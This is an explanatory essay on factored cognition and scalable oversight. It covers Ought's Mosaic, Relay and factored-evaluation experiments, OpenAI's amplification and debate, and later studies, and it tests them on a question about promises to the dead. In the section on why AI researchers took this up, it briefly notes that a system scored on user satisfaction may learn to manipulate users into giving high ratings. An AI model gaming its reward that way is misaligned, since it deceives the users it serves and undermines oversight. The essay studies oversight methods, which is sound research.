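# Splitting Philosophical Questions into Checkable Parts: What Decomposition Experiments Show

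## What does it mean to split a question into parts that can be answered separately?

Factored cognition means dividing a cognitive task, such as answering a question or judging an argument, into small parts and giving each part to a person or computer model that does not see the whole. The name comes from Ought, an American non-profit that began testing the idea on human volunteers in 2018. *Factored Cognition*, the project's main page, describes the goal as solving difficult problems through "small and mostly context-free contributions". Researchers at OpenAI published two closely related schemes, amplification and debate, also in 2018.

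The factored cognition hypothesis is the claim that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by breaking them into self-contained subtasks, each easier than the original, and breaking those down in turn until someone could do each remaining piece in a few minutes. In principle, a large enough group of workers passing short messages could execute any computer program, since each worker could carry out one instruction. But in 2018 nobody knew whether workers who each see only a small part of a problem could come up with the right program to run.

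A subquestion is self-contained if someone can answer it without knowing the larger question it serves. If the original task is a hard physics problem, a stranger should be able to answer the subquestion without knowing that the task involves physics. In ordinary teamwork, by contrast, an engineer designing a car's steering knows that it is for a car and can ask for the vehicle's weight if the specification omits it. Or suppose someone planning a family trip asks, "What does a flight to Bali cost?" A colleague who knows about the trip will look up four return tickets in the school holidays, but a stranger will look up one seat on the cheapest day, which answers the question correctly but doesn't help the planner. To get a useful answer from the stranger, the planner has to include the dates, the airport and the number of children in the question. For some questions, writing in this context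 may be most of the work.

### Two decomposition trees

Subquestions can have subquestions of their own, forming a decomposition tree with the main question at the root and questions that someone answers directly at the leaves. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an everyday example in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, with "Where should I go for my holidays?" as the root. Under it Barnes put questions about which climates the traveller likes, what flights cost and whether the traveller's passport is ready. The passport question might split again, into whether Indonesia admits visitors whose passports are about to expire and how long the passport office takes over an urgent renewal. The worker who gets the renewal question sees only that question, looks up the waiting time and replies "two weeks" without knowing anything about the holiday. One level up, another worker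 sees "Can this person enter Indonesia on 1 March?" and the two short answers from below, and combines them.

A philosophical question can go into the same form. Suppose a woman promised her dying father that she would never sell his orchard, and now she wants to sell it. Is it wrong to break a promise to a dead person? One possible tree, among many, is this:

- Can anyone wrong a person who is already dead?
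  - Can something be bad for a person who never finds out about it?
    - A man's business partner spreads lies about him in a town he will never visit, and he never hears of it. Has something bad happened to him?
  - If selling the orchard wrongs the father, when does the wrong befall him: now, or while he was alive?
- What makes it wrong to break a promise to a living person?
  - If the reason is the disappointment, does it still hold when there is nobody left to disappoint?
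  - If the reason is that a promise gives the other person a claim, does the claim end when he dies?
- Would living people lose something if nobody kept such promises?
  - Do dying people take comfort from promises about what will happen after their death?

The worker who gets the business partner sees a short story about slander, with no mention of death, promises or orchards. Many people would quickly say that yes, something bad has happened to the man. That answer goes up the tree, perhaps with a reason, and a worker higher up has to decide whether it also applies to a man who no longer exists. Most of the philosophical difficulty is now in that decision. If the first worker had known what her answer was for, she might have added that it depended on the man being alive. The worker who gets the last line has an easier question. A survey could find out whether dying people take comfort from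 promises, and the finding would mean the same to someone who had never heard of the orchard.

### Why AI researchers took this up

Training an AI system requires some way to score what it does. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the score can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But no single person can take in enough to judge an economic policy or the security of a large computer network, tasks the paper calls "beyond human scale". Waiting for results does not help much when they take ten years to arrive, as with a new transit system. If trainers instead use something easy to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, the system may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

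Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, described the same difficulty in a June 2019 talk as one of hiring experts. In his example, a patient wants to know whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses, and the available experts care only about the fee or score their answer earns. One says that the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and another says that surgery pays for itself over ten years. The patient cannot tell which answer is better from the answers alone, and knows too little to follow the experts' full reasoning. But the patient can check the answer to a smaller question, such as which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss. Stuhlmüller proposed working upwards from such questions, so that at every level somebody can use the answers below to tell a good answer from a bad one.

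The same reasoning applies when language models answer the questions. Ought's *Factored Cognition* chapter in a later tutorial for programmers presents decomposition as a way to make a model's reasoning explicit, so that people can supervise the steps as well as the final result. It is also easy to isolate the parts when models answer them. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* distinguishes two set-ups whose output looks similar. In one, a model writes its subquestions and answers in a single text, so each answer can draw on the earlier ones. In the other, which the paper calls factored decomposition, the model answers each subquestion in a new context.

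Christiano and colleagues proposed a method called amplification. A person starts with an AI assistant that is not yet good enough to answer a hard question alone. The person asks copies of the assistant one subquestion after another, then uses their answers to write an answer to the original question. Training then teaches the assistant to give directly the answers that the person and the copies reached together, and the cycle repeats with the improved assistant. The method only requires that a person with several copies do better than one copy alone, even if only slightly. Ought illustrates where this leads with a thought experiment in which a person has fifteen minutes for a question and a hundred equally able assistants, each of whom has a hundred assistants, and so on. Paul Christiano calls the idealised version, with endless layers, HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Nobody can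 build it, but it defines the answer a person would reach with unlimited time and help. As Barnes explained to Filan, the claim behind HCH is that a tree made up entirely of people trying to answer well will itself answer well. The 2018 paper offered no evidence for this. Its experiments used a hand-written program to split five computational puzzles, and Christiano and colleagues warned that the experiments had taught them nothing about whether people can split up real-world tasks.

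*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. Both debaters see the question and give an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and only that debater wins. In the paper's holiday example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, so the judge may never hear about beaches or the weather. A debate therefore follows a single path down the tree of possible arguments. That path is evidence about the other branches because an opponent who wanted to win chose it. If this was the weakest spot Alice could find in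 Bob's case, and it holds, the rest probably holds too. This inference assumes that the debaters are roughly equal in strength and that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim.

Their example from arithmetic shows how this works. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some huge number *x*, and how many there are below *x*/2. If her total is false, her count for the lower half or her count for the upper half must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that range in two and Bob picks again. If *x* is *n* binary digits long, about *n* rounds bring them down to a single number, which the judge tests. The judge does some addition and one test, instead of testing up to 2ⁿ numbers. Irving and colleagues prove a more general result about judges who work in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed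 power of the question's length. With perfect debaters, such a judge can decide any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Judging answers without a debate reaches only the class NP, which theorists believe to be much smaller. The original scheme assumed that the honest debater could carry out exponentially many steps of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

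The prime-counting debate works because a total is the sum of its halves, so whenever a claimed total is wrong, Bob can point to a half that is also wrong. Irving and colleagues were unsure how well the procedure would work when a judgment combines several lines of evidence in some way other than adding them up. The verdict on the orchard is such a judgment. Two people could accept the same answer to every subquestion in the tree and still disagree about whether the daughter may sell.

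### Producing answers and judging them

Amplification and Ought's early experiments split the work of producing an answer, which is called factored generation. Factored evaluation splits the work of judging an answer that someone else has produced. Ought illustrated the difference with a small task in an October 2019 update. Under factored generation, a participant gets a sentence and lists all the nouns in it. Under factored evaluation, the participant gets two candidate lists (in Ought's example, just "dog" and "cat") and picks the better one.

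In March 2019, Ought moved from generating answers to evaluating them, for four reasons. First, if human or machine experts can already produce good answers, there is little point in reproducing their ability by combining small pieces of work. Second, checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Third, generation trees for any interesting task turned out to need an enormous amount of work. The obvious remedy was to let experts summarise whole branches and expand only those that an adversary picks in the hope of exposing a failure, which is already much like evaluation. Fourth, a record of people splitting up a task gives a machine learning system examples of good work, but training a system that cannot copy them exactly also requires a way to judge which of two imperfect attempts is better.

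The argument that evaluation needs smaller trees was weaker than it looked, since the same update reports that evaluation trees also grew very large. The argument that matters most for philosophy is that checking an answer, such as a finished Sudoku, is easier than producing one, but it is easy to overrate. Anyone can check a Sudoku by going through its rows, columns and boxes. An essay on promises to the dead has no equivalent set of checks, so judging it is easier than writing it only if it contains parts that a judge can settle.

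### Conceptual questions and checkable parts

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to a ground truth about it or a widely accepted method of resolving it, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Questions about free will and consciousness are conceptual, as are most questions in ethics. The question of whether a fast algorithm exists for factoring large numbers is hard but not conceptual, because mathematicians agree on what would settle it. The question of whether a certain chemical causes cancer is not conceptual either.

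Many questions mix philosophical parts with parts that can be proved or estimated. Which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question, but a proof can show whether a given list of properties contradicts itself. Even the sample tree that Christiano and colleagues drew up for comparing two transit systems lists "our intrinsic time preferences" alongside construction costs and waiting times. An engineer can estimate the costs, but philosophers still argue about time preferences, that is, how much less a benefit should count because it comes later.

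Cooper and colleagues think that people can judge arguments on such matters more easily than conclusions. It is hard to say whether utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall, is the best moral theory, but easier to say whether a particular objection to it is any good. The objection that the theory struggles with infinite amounts of good is a sensible reply to someone who has proposed it without qualification, but nearly irrelevant to someone who has limited it to finite cases. The judge therefore has to know what the other side said. Cooper and colleagues include this in their thesis, which says that arguments are easier to evaluate in the context of the claims and considerations around them. This is in tension with factored cognition, which gives the person answering each of the smallest subquestions as little context as possible.

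A part of a philosophical argument is checkable if someone can reliably decide whether it is correct without first settling the whole question. If a worker will see only that part, it must also include any context the answer depends on, as the flight question had to include the dates. "Do dying people take comfort from such promises?" is checkable. "Does this conclusion follow from these premises?" usually is too, provided the premises are clearly worded. "Can anyone wrong a person who is already dead?" is not, because settling it would settle most of the question about the orchard. The case of the slandered man is harder to classify. People answer quickly and often agree, but they have only intuition to rely on, so a worker who says "yes" can't show a doubter that the answer is right.

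## Can a group solve a hard problem when each member sees only a piece?

In the second half of 2018, Ought ran two factored generation experiments with volunteers. In Mosaic, participants answered reading comprehension questions by building a decomposition tree. In Relay, they worked on programming puzzles one after another, for ten minutes each. Together, the experiments took about 100 hours of participants' time (Ought, December 2018). Before that, people had only tried the software alone, answering subquestions they had written themselves, so they remembered what each one was for. In summer 2018, Ought had planned to find out how much harder it is to split up a question when the workers are isolated from one another (Ought, 2018).

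People can do some tasks just as well when each of them sees only a piece. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built a program called Affable that stores people's answers to subquestions and reuses them. Elkins tried it on the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. After a person had worked through two small expressions, Affable could handle every later expression without help. This works because the lambda calculus, unlike reading comprehension, has rules for each step that stay the same whatever the expression is for.

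### Reading comprehension in 90-second pieces

Mosaic is a web application that shows each participant one workspace at a time, containing a question, any answers to its subquestions, and space to write an answer or new subquestions. Longer texts appear as pointers, which a participant can open or pass along unopened. Ought had planned for a human manager to assign the workspaces, but this proved harder than expected, so it used software instead. The software prevented two people from working on the same workspace and scheduled subquestions before the questions that depended on them.

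In November and December 2018, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies risks from AI) and similar organisations. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, including time discussing strategy. In all but one session, the questions came from the SAT, an American college admissions test in which candidates read a passage and choose from four answers to each question about it. Until the last session, participants generally had 90 seconds per workspace, which was too little time to read an SAT passage of 500 words or more and answer a question about it.

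Suppose a group has to answer a multiple-choice question about why the narrator of a story mentions her brother's coat. One participant might ask which paragraph the coat appears in, a second might find it, and a third might say what happened just before that in the story. A fourth, who has seen none of the text, then has to choose between the four options based on those replies.

One person needs five to ten minutes for a question of this kind, but splitting it up took at least one to two hours, according to Ought. The overhead is a factor of 12 if the five-minute questions took one hour and the ten-minute questions took two, but it could be as low as 6 (an hour for a ten-minute question) or as high as 24 (two hours for a five-minute one). These factors are minimums because the hours are. Ought did not specify whether it meant clock time or total labour, but labour fits better with the rest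 of the record. In the second session, the participants had five questions, and seven to ten people working for an hour can give each one 1.4 to 2 person-hours, minus the time for discussion. That is barely enough, and across the sessions the groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. If Ought meant clock time, with several people working on each question, the overhead in labour was even larger.

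Ought thought that the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time, and it changed the set-up in two ways. First, it limited characters instead of seconds. A 90-second turn forces people to work in small pieces, but it also makes them frantic, which may make the task harder than splitting alone would. In the new version, a workspace could take in and send out at most 400 characters, but participants could think for as long as they liked.

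The second change was to bring in oracles. An oracle is a participant with full background information and no limits, who answers a subquestion directly so that nobody has to split it further. When a subquestion would clearly split without trouble, such as "Which paragraph mentions the coat?", the oracle answers it, and the other participants spend their time on the parts where splitting might fail. This makes experiments practical, but the result then depends on someone having guessed correctly which branches were uninformative. Letting an adversary pick the branches, as in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), partly solves this, because the choice no longer rests with someone who hopes that the method works.

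The participants also had to learn how to work together. In early trials, Ought asked them to limit their own actions, for instance by not opening too many pointers. Later it let them do anything the software allowed. The participants never settled whether someone who couldn't use the time allotted to a branch well should spend it anyway or return it. Ought concluded that it needed a mostly stable group that could get better at splitting questions over many sessions.

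Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that these participants could learn to answer SAT questions reliably. But they were improving by practising on one kind of question, and Ought suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the hardest part of the problem. Stuhlmüller later explained that the experiments up to then had been meant to get feedback on the set-up, which changed a lot from week to week. The seven sessions therefore did not all test the same method, and the participants were not typical because they already knew the theory behind the research. The sessions do show that splitting even a short reading task takes beginners a lot of work.

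### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ben Goldhaber, who ran the Relay experiment, dropped the tree structure. Participants could organise the work however they liked, but each had only ten minutes. The first player received a problem and began making notes in a shared document and writing code in a shared editor. After ten minutes the next player took over both. Later players could see all the earlier work, so Relay restricts information less strictly than Mosaic does. The time limit still restricts how much they can read, because a player who spends all ten minutes reading has no time left to contribute.

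The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. In one of the easier ones, the solver counts the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The answer is 190,569,291. A program that also counts 100 on its own gives a total one higher, which the website rejects. Goldhaber's relays ended when a player entered a number that the website accepted.

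In December 2018, Ought counted 98 people who had signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems in about 47 hours. A later count was 103 people and 48 hours. An attempt here means one person's ten-minute turn, since 281 such turns add up to about 47 hours. Twenty-five problems had at least five attempts, and the players solved four problems.

One success was Prize Strings, in which players had to work out how many different attendance records would earn a pupil a prize. They built quickly on one another's work and had the answer within three turns. Players came close on other problems. In A Scoop of Blancmange, they had to find the area of an oddly shaped region to eight decimal places, and after 13 attempts their answer was off by one in the last place. Project Euler counts that as wrong, though anyone judging the group's reasoning would probably call it a success.

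The longest chain had 41 players, who had to count the numbers in which every digit from 0 to 9 appears and neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program recorded which digits it had used, but one line failed to record the first digit. The players made a good deal of progress, but the error was still there after nearly seven hours of combined work. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the code, which took longer than the ten minutes each player had.

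One participant later said that they made the most progress when an earlier player had left a specific job to do. On a problem about prime numbers, for example, the group needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A programmer can write such a test in ten minutes without knowing the larger problem. In the terms of factored cognition, the earlier player had found a self-contained subquestion. Some problems instead came with a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step, and reading it could take up the whole turn.

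Players developed habits that made such jobs more common. They spent part of a turn tidying the notes and restating the problem in simpler words for the next person. They wrote tests for parts of the program and kept lists that separated tasks ready to start from those still too vague. Some bracketed or crossed out parts of the notes so newcomers could see what to skip. Ought found these ideas reasonable but did not think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies work best.

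The players solved only four of the 40 problems, which is weaker evidence against the method than it seems. The experimenters estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. The 281 turns averaged seven per problem, or 70 minutes, so a typical problem received about as much work as one person would have put in, with no extra time for handing the work over. If handing over multiplied the work by 12, as splitting did in Mosaic, the problems would have needed between 24 and 108 turns each. Only the longest chain was clearly in that range.

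Goldhaber did not give the relay players' problems to a comparable group of people working alone. The players' skill varied widely, and some could not have solved a Project Euler problem with any amount of time. As Ought pointed out, this makes it hard to attribute a failure to the splitting. Most players were also new to the format. Players took several turns to learn to leave the problem in better shape for the next person instead of making as much progress as they could themselves. Relay with inexperienced strangers was probably much less efficient than solo work. Ought stopped the experiment, so it is unknown how a practised team would have done.

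### The comparison Ought did not make

Researchers have since run controlled versions with language models. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the player must work out that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. A player gets a fixed number of moves, called a life, and the next life begins from a different position in the same world. In one setup, a single model played eight lives and remembered them all. In the other, a chain of eight copies played one life each, and each copy passed on a note of at most 300 characters. All six models Liu tested learned less in the chain, which after eight lives had got about as far as the single player had after four.

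In Liu's study, most of the loss came from writing each note from only the previous note and a single life, and little of it came from the notes being short. A rule that takes several lives to notice never gets into the notes if each writer has seen only one. When the writer could consult the full record of every earlier life, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. Telling the writers to record their evidence, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, changed little. The designers' notes stated the rules of each world within 300 characters, and a model that received one reached the goal in 95.8% of lives, against 0.6% without it. This suggests that Mosaic's 400-character limit need not be a serious obstacle, as long as the writer already understands what matters.

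Passing on the complete record instead of a note removed the loss. Relay's players also had the complete record, but unlike a language model, they could not take in ten pages at once. People are not always worse at passing on what they learn, though. Liu took the design from a 2021 experiment in which Tessler and colleagues had chains of eight people play video games they had never seen. Each person had two lives, then wrote a message to the next player. These chains improved about as quickly as people who played alone and could restart as often as they wanted. Perhaps two lives were enough to work out most of what mattered in those games, since Liu's models also lost nothing in worlds they could learn that quickly.

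Mosaic divided up a text as well as the work, and in *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much dividing information lowers a model's success rate. They took 32 tasks that a model can usually solve alone, such as finding a path through a maze, then gave two copies of the model half the information each and let them exchange messages. Of the 11 models tested, the weakest lost about half of their success rate, and stronger ones lost less. The pairs failed mostly because they communicated poorly. They asserted facts that neither had been given, didn't ask for what they were missing, never put the two halves together, or accepted the other's answer without working it out again. Instructions aimed at these four mistakes recovered a substantial part of the loss. Such instructions can't help a worker in a strict decomposition tree get a missing fact, because she cannot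 ask the person above her what the question is for.

All of these tasks were small enough for one person or model to handle whole. Anchan and Sen (2026) explain why this matters in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. Models make more mistakes as the text in front of them gets longer, and splitting the work avoids some of those mistakes but introduces others at each handover. Splitting helps only when the mistakes it avoids outweigh the ones it introduces. On a bookkeeping task, predictions from this trade-off came within nine percentage points of the success rate they measured. One reader can easily keep a whole SAT passage in mind, so splitting the work in Mosaic had almost no benefit, and the factor of 12 was nearly all overhead. Christiano and colleagues proposed amplification for tasks too large for any one person, where nobody can say how long one person would take.

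### Answers that someone can look up

Ought could run these experiments because the tasks had answers that could be checked. The SAT has an answer key, and Project Euler checks each number as soon as a player enters it. Without that check, nobody would have known that the Blancmange answer was wrong in its last digit. The 41st player in the longest chain might have seen a plausible total and declared the problem solved. When Ought switched from producing answers to judging arguments in 2019, it still used reading comprehension, where a quotation from the text can settle many disputes.

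A relay on the orchard question would have no website to reject a wrong verdict at the end. Suppose an early player writes in the notes that a promise lapses once nobody is left who could release the promiser. Some philosophers would accept that, but others would say that a promise nobody can release you from binds you for good. If later players have ten minutes each and take the note as settled, they will build on it as the programmers built on the faulty line.

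Oracles would not help either. In Mosaic, an oracle only had to read the passage to be able to answer. A moral philosopher can read everything on whether the dead can be wronged and take as much time as she likes, and an equally well-read colleague may still give the opposite answer.

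## Can judges who see one step at a time tell good arguments from bad ones?

From March to December 2019, Ought tested factored evaluation on texts that the judges could not read in full. It began with album reviews from the music website Pitchfork. Two experts who could read the whole review each proposed an answer to the question of what the reviewer thought of the album. The judge had to pick one of the two answers but could read at most 650 characters.

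One expert was honest and the other malicious. Stuhlmüller explained in the June 2019 talk that Ought asked the honest expert to be as accurate as possible. The malicious expert had to write an answer that would fool the judge, but that anyone who had read the whole text would clearly recognise as wrong. Only the malicious expert could earn a reward, and Ought trusted the honest one to act in good faith. Neither could misquote the review or misstate where a quotation appeared in it, so quotations were the one thing the judge could trust.

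Before choosing, the judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started a new game, in which the two experts again gave rival answers and a different judge, who could also ask questions, had to choose between them. A line of questioning ended only when a judge chose an answer without asking another question.

Stuhlmüller illustrated this with a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. The first judge has to decide whether the plan could have worked. One answer is that it had fundamental problems, and the other is that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Both sound plausible to someone who hasn't read the article. The judge asks for an argument and learns that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat out of pykrete. Another judge then has to decide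 how strong that argument is. A few questions further down, a judge sees only the question of whether the presenters doubted that pykrete would work at full scale, with two quotations as rival answers. The first is that pykrete is bulletproof, and the second is that the presenters had built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way. The judge doesn't need to know anything about the war to see that the second answer is clearly better.

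### Games that did not finish

If every judge used all six questions, there would be six games on the level below the first, 36 on the next and 216 on the one after that. Real games stayed much smaller but could still be too big. In an extreme case that Ought described in October 2019, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months, and nobody had yet chosen an answer to the main question. An unfinished game gives no evidence about whether the honest expert would have won. Ought therefore introduced a version much more like a debate, called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree on a single path down the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else.

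Ought had expected people to discover good strategies on their own if it gave them rules and feedback, and they did invent some. Judges could ask the experts how likely each answer was to be the better one and which parts of it were likely to mislead. They could also ask the experts what procedure to use, and then follow it. Or they could have each expert first write out a complete argument in a standard format, then check the two arguments piece by piece. But none of these strategies seemed sufficient by itself, and many of those tried depended on the rules of this game or on the texts being album reviews. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with some knowledge of probability and logic, needed to work on strategies intensively.

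The games also showed that one judge per question is not enough. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or picked the wrong answer by accident, and one mistake could give the malicious expert the win. Ought began giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote. In October 2019 it acknowledged that it had not yet shown factored evaluation to work reliably on these texts. It decided to design the strategies itself and to start with one-layer trees.

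### Claim trees about film reviews

In the next experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Saunders, Rachbach, Evans and colleagues (2020) gave judges finished arguments, much as in the third of those strategies, instead of having them ask questions. An expert, who was an Ought employee, read a randomly selected film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which.

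The same expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, by writing subclaims that supported it and choosing quotations that supported each subclaim. For the claim about gender relations, the subclaims might be that the heroine runs the family business and that the film makes fun of a man who tells her to stay at home. A second expert, who had also read the review, tried to undermine each step with rebuttals, which also had to be quotations. A rebuttal might show that the first expert had taken a line out of context.

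Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters each of supporting quotations and rebuttals. At depth 2, the experimenters split the argument between different judges. Some saw the root claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was given those quotations. A judge of the subclaim about the family business would not know that the argument was about gender relations. Depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average.

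In debate as Irving and colleagues described it, the judge usually reads the entire exchange before declaring a winner. Here, Saunders and colleagues instead used the separate judgments, rather than any one judge's verdict, to calculate whether the whole argument succeeded.

### Turning many judgments into one verdict

The experimenters used a weakest-link rule, under which they accepted an argument only if the judges accepted every step. If the judges found three subclaims well supported and the fourth doubtful, the experimenters counted the root claim as false.

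The rule suits arguments in which every step is necessary. *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) defends it for such cases on the grounds that a chain of reasoning cannot be more reliable than its least reliable step. The paper cites a 2024 finding by Jacovi and colleagues that a language model's least confident step predicts whether its reasoning will fail better than any average does. But it treats the rule as the cautious end of a range, with the ordinary average in the middle, and argues that evaluators should openly choose a point on that range and test their choice.

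The weakest-link rule is too strict when an argument gives several independent reasons for one conclusion, as philosophers' arguments often do. Suppose someone argues that the daughter should keep the orchard because her father had a claim on her, because her brothers rely on her word and because she would regret selling. If judges reject the point about regret, the other two reasons may still be enough, but under the rule the whole argument fails. Ought's procedure could not correct this, because the judges at the top assessed how likely the root claim was only on the assumption that all the subclaims were true.

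The weakest-link rule is lenient in another respect. If an argument needs four independent steps and each is 70% likely to be right, the chance that all four are right is 24%. With a threshold of 50%, the weakest-link rule would accept this argument, but multiplying the probabilities would lead to its rejection. Which method is better may depend on what the scores are for. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), one model scored the steps in another model's mathematical reasoning, and the scores guided the search for a final answer. Average accuracy hardly changed whether the experimenters multiplied the step scores, took the lowest or took the mean. Those scores only had to favour better solutions over worse ones, whereas Ought had to accept or reject each argument separately, so the threshold for failing a step mattered.

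At least four people judged each step, and the experimenters had to combine their estimates before applying the rule. They took a chosen percentile of the estimates and compared it with a threshold. In their worked example, four judges give a step probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The 25th percentile, found by linear interpolation between the two lowest estimates, is 17.5%. If the threshold is 50%, the step fails, and so does the whole tree.

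A low percentile gives more weight to sceptics, which mattered because the judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps the mean judgment was above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Averaging the judgments would have let more false claims through.

### Results at three depths

Ought built 51 trees and collected 2,722 judgments. The depth-0 judgments confirmed that people could not guess which claims were true. The median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when participants had to choose between "true" and "false", they got 20 of the 51 claims right.

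Saunders and colleagues cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that are true. Recall is the share of true claims the procedure accepts, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. For each depth, they looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%. The results cover all 51 trees at depths 0 and 1, but 49 at depth 2, because two trees had a step with fewer than four judgments.

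| | Depth 0: claim only | Depth 1: claim and quotations | Depth 2: subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Slightly more than half the claims were false, so someone who rejected every claim without reading anything would have an accuracy of about 0.51. The depth-2 judges, with an accuracy of 0.69, got nine more trees right than that, and the depth-1 judges got seven more. With about 50 trees, the standard error is about seven percentage points, which is roughly how far the accuracy would typically move if Ought repeated the experiment with new trees. Both results are at least two standard errors above 0.51, but they differ from each other by less than one. The apparent gain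 in precision is also tiny. If the depth-2 judges had accepted one more false claim, their precision would have been 0.83, almost the same as at depth 1.

Some further evidence suggests that the judges noticed real faults. Saunders and colleagues took the 25th percentile of the judgments for each step. At least one step fell below 25% in nine of the 25 trees for false claims, but in only one of the 24 trees for true claims. If the judgments were unrelated to the truth, a split at least this uneven in the right direction would occur less than 1% of the time. So when judges firmly rejected a step, the claim was usually false. But 16 false claims had no step rated this low, so passing such a test would be only weak evidence for an argument.

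### Why the result is fragile

Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data. It had set a threshold beforehand based on earlier work, but the set-up had since changed too much for the comparison to be useful. If both settings could be any whole number up to 100, there were about 10,000 combinations to try on roughly 50 trees, and some would do well by luck. In the depth-0 column, for example, judges had no argument to go on, but the best setting still gave them perfect precision because it accepted only two claims and both happened to be true.

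The best settings differed greatly between the two depths. At depth 1, the best setting was the 30th percentile with a threshold of 69%, so a claim passed if roughly seven in ten judges rated it above 69%. At depth 2, it was the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23%. The 1st percentile of seven or eight judgments is practically the lowest one. Each depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments in total, so a single judge who was very sceptical about one step could usually make the whole argument fail.

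Other settings gave much worse results on the same depth-2 judgments. With the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29%, accuracy was 0.67 and precision 0.90. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, which someone might well have picked in advance, accuracy fell to 0.59 and precision to 0.60. With the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 0.55, precision 0.60 and recall 0.25. Since about half of the claims were true, a precision of 0.60 is not much better than believing all of them. Saunders and colleagues mapped all the combinations, and only a few had both high precision and high accuracy.

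The settings matter so much because the judges disagreed widely. Given the same step and evidence, some considered a claim very likely and others very unlikely. Ought had expected to need several judges to smooth out occasional mistakes, but the disagreements were more than occasional. Nearly everyone rated some true claims highly, but no false claim got consistently low ratings. Saunders and colleagues suspected the task was not clear enough and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

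The most serious gap in the evidence for factored cognition is that judges haven't been shown to do better at depth 2 than at depth 1. A depth-1 argument has only one step, so a single judge sees all of it. The improvement from depth 0 to depth 1 therefore shows that quotations help people who haven't read a review, but it isn't evidence about splitting. Splitting would be useful if deeper trees let judges assess claims that they couldn't assess in one step. The depth-2 judges even had a small advantage, since those at the top of the tree could see up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges had 200 characters of quotations. (Some of the extra characters were standard phrases with no information.) Saunders and colleagues also had no group that read a whole depth-2 tree at once, so nobody knows how much the judges lost by seeing only one step.

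Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose wrote the trees, with instructions to write claims that suited depth-2 trees. Most of the claims were close to the text, because a small tree can't support a long chain of inference. These choices could have made the method look better than it is. Saunders and colleagues replied that the mixed results suggest they hadn't happened to pick especially convenient claims. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how the method would do on claims written by someone else.

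Smaller problems could have biased the results in either direction. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree, which could give them context they weren't supposed to have. Ought tried to avoid this when assigning work, asked participants whether it had happened, and discarded the affected judgments. It also adjusted the instructions slightly during the experiment, and some steps received more judgments than others.

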